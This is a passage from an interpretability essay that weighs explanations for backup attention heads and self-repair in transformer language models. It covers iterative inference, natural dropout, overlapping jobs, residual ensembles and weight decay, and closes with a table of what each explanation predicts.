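Their other main evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which the backup name movers copied names when given the main name movers' input. But as Rushing and Nanda note, this intervention has the same effect as zero-ablating every head and MLP layer in between, so it doesn't isolate a "done" signal. Both examples also come from GPT-2 models, where dropout could have trained the heads to respond this way.

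Gupta and colleagues' path-patching test in Pythia is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the retrieval heads send a "done" signal directly to the backup heads. Cutting the direct connection should also have removed that signal, yet the backup heads hardly responded. The signal could still reach them through other components.

Gupta and colleagues also tracked the model's running guess by converting the residual stream after each layer into logits. In the four smaller Pythia models, the margin for the right name rose above its final value and then fell. In the two largest, it was highest at the output. They suggest that smaller models overshoot and correct themselves, while larger ones form the answer with less need for correction. The known suppressors reduced the margin by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model, but only 0.2 in the 12B model. However, the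 overshoot depends on the comparison used, because the right name's lead over the average logit of all other tokens was largest at the final layer in all six models.

Later layers can't take over the work of every head. Rushing and Nanda cite the S-inhibition heads, the four heads in GPT-2 Small that steer the name movers away from "John". A replacement would have to act before the name movers, which leaves few layers where it could be. Induction heads and previous-token heads also seemed to go unrepaired. Rushing and Nanda conclude that some tasks may be too basic or too resource-intensive for several heads to share in this way.

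Iterative inference explains why a head that could do a job stays inactive, but not why the model has several such heads. It is also compatible with superposition, since interference could be what leaves a job unfinished. If iterative inference is the cause, the amount of backup should depend on how many later layers can do the job, so a deeper model should have more backup than a shallower one of the same width. Backup heads should also respond when a job is left unfinished for any reason, such as the main head attending too weakly to a name far back in the text. If superposition is the cause, the amount of backup should depend on how much the features overlap, so it could differ even between models of the same depth.

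### Natural dropout

McGrath and colleagues suggest that backups may be useful only during training. If gradient descent occasionally broke a component, this would act as a kind of "natural dropout", and a network that could tolerate the failure would do better. They emphasize that this is conjecture, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of it.

Such failures could happen because each training step changes all the weights at once based on a limited sample of text, so a step that helps on that sample can damage what a head does on other text. Until later steps repair the head, gradient descent favours any other component that compensates for the damage.

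Suppose a name mover normally contributes 3 logits but fails on 1% of training steps. In the earlier two-candidate example, losing that contribution raised the loss by 0.644. A perfect backup would therefore reduce the loss by 0.006 per relevant token on average, about a tenth of the reduction with 10% dropout.

A backup learned this way might not last, though. Dropout continues at the same rate while it is on, but natural failures probably become rarer as the training steps get smaller. A fully dormant backup then has no effect on the loss, so nothing maintains it. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would slowly erase it. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight shrinks by 0.003% per step. After 100,000 steps, it would be at about 5% of its original value. The backup would survive if it had another use or if failures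 kept happening.

Researchers could test natural dropout by training copies of a model with larger or smaller steps, or by briefly damaging a head during training. If the conjecture is right, models with more failures should end up with more backup even if their features overlap equally. Existing checkpoints are less promising evidence. Gupta and colleagues examined checkpoints of four Pythia models, but these were up to 43,000 steps apart, and a head could fail and recover many times in between. They also tracked suppression in the undamaged models, not backup.

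### Overlapping jobs

In the exchange about GPT-Neo, a commenter suggested that backup heads might mainly serve other functions and help with the task under study only incidentally. This would explain why a model trained without dropout has backup heads, because their other functions would justify the parameters they use.

Such a function could easily lower the average loss more than backup does. Suppose a head's main function applies to 1% of tokens and lowers the loss on each of them by 0.2, which lowers the average loss per token by 0.002. In the earlier example, a backup for a neuron with correlated features could lower it by at most 0.0013, even though those features collided on a fifth of the relevant tokens.

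The backup name movers fit this explanation because they sometimes move names in ordinary text while the model is intact. The erratic compensation that Rushing and Nanda measured also fits, since it looks more like a side effect than a dedicated backup.

The compensation might be even more accidental, a reaction to any large disturbance. The control experiment by Gong and colleagues counts against this, because removing other sets of heads did similar damage but did not trigger the documented backup heads. Heads whose main functions are related to that of the removed head could still compensate by accident.

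It is harder to explain why the backups are inactive. In GPT-2 Small, the main name movers inhibit them, whereas we would expect two heads with overlapping functions to both contribute all the time (parallel redundancy). One possible reason is that the model would be overconfident if every capable head added its full contribution. A head could then have its own function, be inhibited when another head has already acted, and work as a backup even though no head ever failed during training.

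This explanation overlaps with the superposition argument, which also assumes that components have several functions. To distinguish the two, researchers could ablate a backup head in an otherwise intact model and find the ordinary texts on which the model's predictions worsen most. If the model learned the backup because of superposition, interference should disrupt the main circuit on many of these texts. If the backup head mainly does something else, the model shouldn't need the main circuit on most of them.

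### Residual networks as ensembles

Redundancy could also arise because transformers are residual networks. McGrath and colleagues cite Veit and colleagues (2016), who found that residual networks for image classification behave like ensembles of shallower networks. Most of the paths that mattered were short, and layers often didn't depend on one another.

A network with two layers, f and g, shows where the paths come from. The first layer turns an input x into x + f(x). If g is linear, the second layer turns this into

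x + f(x) + g(x) + g(f(x))

Residual connections give the input a direct route past each layer. In a two-layer network, the input can therefore pass through both layers, either one, or neither, which makes four paths. Removing one layer leaves two of them intact. With ten layers there are 1,024 paths, and removing one layer leaves 512. Real layers aren't linear, so the paths don't separate this neatly, but the direct route past each layer is always there. In a network without residual connections, the only path runs through every layer, so removing any layer breaks it.

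The best evidence in language models comes from *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026), which measured how far each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia-410M. The first and last layers turned it by almost a right angle, while most middle layers turned it by small, similar amounts. This even pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. Across the Pythia models, the average turn in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. If additional layers mainly computed new, more abstract features, the earlier layers should have looked much the same in shallow and deep models.

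They then fitted a formula to about 200 results from Chinchilla models of different shapes:

loss = a / m^0.98 + b / ℓ^1.2 + c / D^0.30 + L₀

Here m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, D is the amount of training data and L₀ is the loss that no model could avoid. The part of the loss that depends on depth is roughly proportional to 1/ℓ, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 in the exponent.

Averaging across layers would produce this pattern. If each of ℓ layers estimates the same thing with an independent error of variance σ², the average has an error of variance σ²/ℓ. The loss grows with the square of the error near the best prediction, so it also falls as 1/ℓ. The team checked this in small residual networks trained to imitate deeper ones. The loss of the smaller networks fell roughly as 1/ℓ when the deeper network's layers were unrelated. It fell as 1/ℓ³, once training had converged,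 when those layers were all identical, so that the residual stream followed a smooth path.

Neighbouring layers in Pythia changed the residual stream in nearly unrelated directions, so the layers don't seem to refine a guess along a smooth path. Rushing and Nanda's version of the iterative inference hypothesis doesn't need a smooth path, because different heads can do separate jobs.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues say they cannot rule out other mechanisms with the same scaling. They don't identify what individual layers do, but suggest that layers may form groups that each average over their own task. On the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they found two such groups in Pythia-12B. The earlier group appears to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and the later one extracts "Seattle".

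Some measurements don't fit a simple ensemble. Patrawala and colleagues found that the outputs of different attention layers tend to point in similar directions, as we would expect if the layers repeat one another's work. But the output of each MLP layer tended to oppose the outputs of both the previous MLP layer and the attention layer before it. We wouldn't expect this from an ensemble whose members make independent errors.

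The larger problem is that averaging produces parallel redundancy, in which the remaining components don't compensate for a lost one. Ensembling can therefore explain why language models still work after losing a layer, but not why a later attention layer in McGrath and colleagues' model contributed more after they ablated an earlier one.

Superposition and averaging could both contribute to the loss in the fitted formula. An earlier study by the same lead author attributed the width-dependent part of the loss to interference, while averaging would explain the depth-dependent part. Varying width and depth separately would therefore help distinguish the two. Adding layers should make an ensemble more tolerant of losing any one layer, even if the features overlap as much as before.

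### Weight decay

Weight decay acts roughly like a penalty in the loss on the sum of the squared weights, which appears to favour spreading a contribution over several components. A single weight of 3 that supplies 3 logits has a square of 9. Two weights of 1.5 supply the same total, but their squares sum to 4.5, and the squares of four weights of 0.75 sum to 2.25. In general, the squares of n equal weights that together supply c logits sum to c²/n.

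However, a contribution usually depends on more than one weight. An attention head multiplies what it reads by two matrices in turn before it writes the result to the residual stream, and an MLP neuron has input weights and output weights. In the simplest case, each component contributes the product of an input weight and an output weight. For a contribution of c/n, the sum of the two squared weights is smallest when both weights are √(c/n), which gives 2c/n. The total across all n components is then 2c, regardless of n. If each contribution is a product of three weights, the smallest total is 3c^(2/3)n^(1/3), which increases with n.

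For a contribution of 3 logits, the costs are:

| Components | One weight each | Product of two weights | Product of three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 9.9 |

Weight decay therefore favours spreading a contribution across neurons only if most of the necessary weights already exist. For example, several neurons may already detect a feature for other purposes, so only their output weights have to change. Because the neurons' functions overlap, spreading the contribution would add little weight, and weight decay would favour this.

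The argument doesn't extend to dormant backups. Their weights add to the penalty even when they contribute nothing, so weight decay should discourage them, though it may be too weak to matter much. Patrawala and colleagues note that the opposition between neighbouring layers in OLMo grew stronger during training despite weight decay, even though it seems wasteful for one layer to write something and another to remove it.

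Rushing and Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues did not compare models trained with different amounts of weight decay, so their results can't show whether it affects compensation. Researchers could test this directly by training otherwise identical models with and without weight decay. If weight decay causes redundancy, the models trained with it should spread each contribution more evenly. Researchers would also need to check that features overlap equally in both sets of models, because weight decay could change the overlap too.

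### Recovery from corrupted text

These explanations all concern damage inside the network. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) instead damaged the text and asked how models still reach the right answer.

Garg and Beck trained two small transformers without MLP layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The larger one has ten layers, eight heads per layer and 4 million parameters. It saw only intact sequences in training. In the tests, they replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers without changing the correct next number. The larger model was right 95% of the time when 10% of the numbers were replaced with zeros, 67% when 30% were replaced, and 23% when half were replaced.

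To see where the recovery happened, they copied activations from a run on the intact sequence into a run on the corrupted one. In the first layer, copying at the corrupted positions had about 20 times as much effect as copying elsewhere. A few layers later, the uncorrupted positions mattered more, and by the last layer almost all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. They found a similar shift in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on science, common-sense and reading-comprehension questions.

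They also disrupted attention heads in the ten-layer model by making them attend equally to all earlier positions. Doing this to all eight heads in one layer reduced accuracy on sequences with 30% zeros only from 67% to 65%, averaged over the choice of layer. If any single layer had been essential, the average would have dropped to about 60%.

This fits both an ensemble and iterative inference, because useful information builds up over many layers and no single layer is essential. But it is weak evidence for either. The disrupted heads still passed on an average of the earlier text, and the test didn't measure whether other heads changed their contributions. The sequences themselves are also redundant. In 2, 4, 0, 8, 10, the remaining numbers are enough to work out that 12 comes next, so a model can recover by relying on them, without spare components.

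Garg and Beck call the recovery spontaneous because the small models never trained on corrupted sequences. But they trained both models with 10% dropout, so the models had already been exposed to missing information inside the network. They disrupted heads only in a model trained with dropout, so the result doesn't show how one trained without it would respond.

Another of their experiments supports an assumption behind natural dropout, that models can learn to tolerate damage that occurs in training. They trained the ten-layer model further on sequences in which half the numbers were zeros. Before this training, its accuracy fell to 50% when they corrupted 40% of a sequence. Afterwards, it fell that far only when they corrupted 90%. Its accuracy on intact sequences hardly changed, from 99.9% to 99.7%. Nanda's guess about superposition relies on the same assumption, so this result doesn't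 favour either explanation.

The study could also help researchers find texts on which a circuit fails without any ablation. A simple classifier that used only the pretrained models' early activations on a corrupted prompt could often predict failure. About 78% of the time, it gave a higher risk score to a prompt the model would get wrong than to one it would get right. Researchers could compare the backup heads' contributions on high-risk and low-risk prompts, though they would still have to check that the failure was in the main circuit.

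### What each explanation predicts

The evidence on model size doesn't clearly favour any explanation. Larger Pythia models restored less of what they lost on the "Mary and John" task. Larger models generally have more layers, so this result counts against iterative inference if the additional layers contain more heads that can compensate. It is weaker evidence about an ensemble. Superposition could explain the decline if larger models have less interference, but nobody has shown that they do.

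Layer position also does little to distinguish the explanations. McGrath and colleagues found the most compensation in the middle layers, but any explanation in which later components respond predicts less compensation near the end of the network, where few components remain. Texts on which the main circuit fails naturally would be a better test, because the explanations differ on whether a backup should respond and to which failures. The table lists what each explanation predicts, all else being equal.

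| Explanation | Model size | Layer position | Texts on which the main circuit fails naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Less backup if larger models have less interference | Most for components that suffer the most interference | Backups contribute more when an overlapping feature disrupts the main circuit |
| Iterative inference | More backup in deeper models | Less towards the end, as fewer capable heads remain | Backups contribute more whenever the job is unfinished, whatever the cause |
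| Natural dropout | Depends on how often components fail in training | Most for components that often failed in training | Backups contribute more if the failure resembles one from training |
| Overlapping jobs | Less backup if heads in larger models are more specialized | Wherever a later head has a related job | Backups help on some texts and not on others, depending on their main jobs |
| Ensemble of paths | More parallel redundancy in deeper models | Mostly in the middle layers, which behave alike | Other layers limit the damage but don't contribute more |
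| Weight decay | No clear trend | No clear pattern | Parallel copies limit the damage but don't contribute more |
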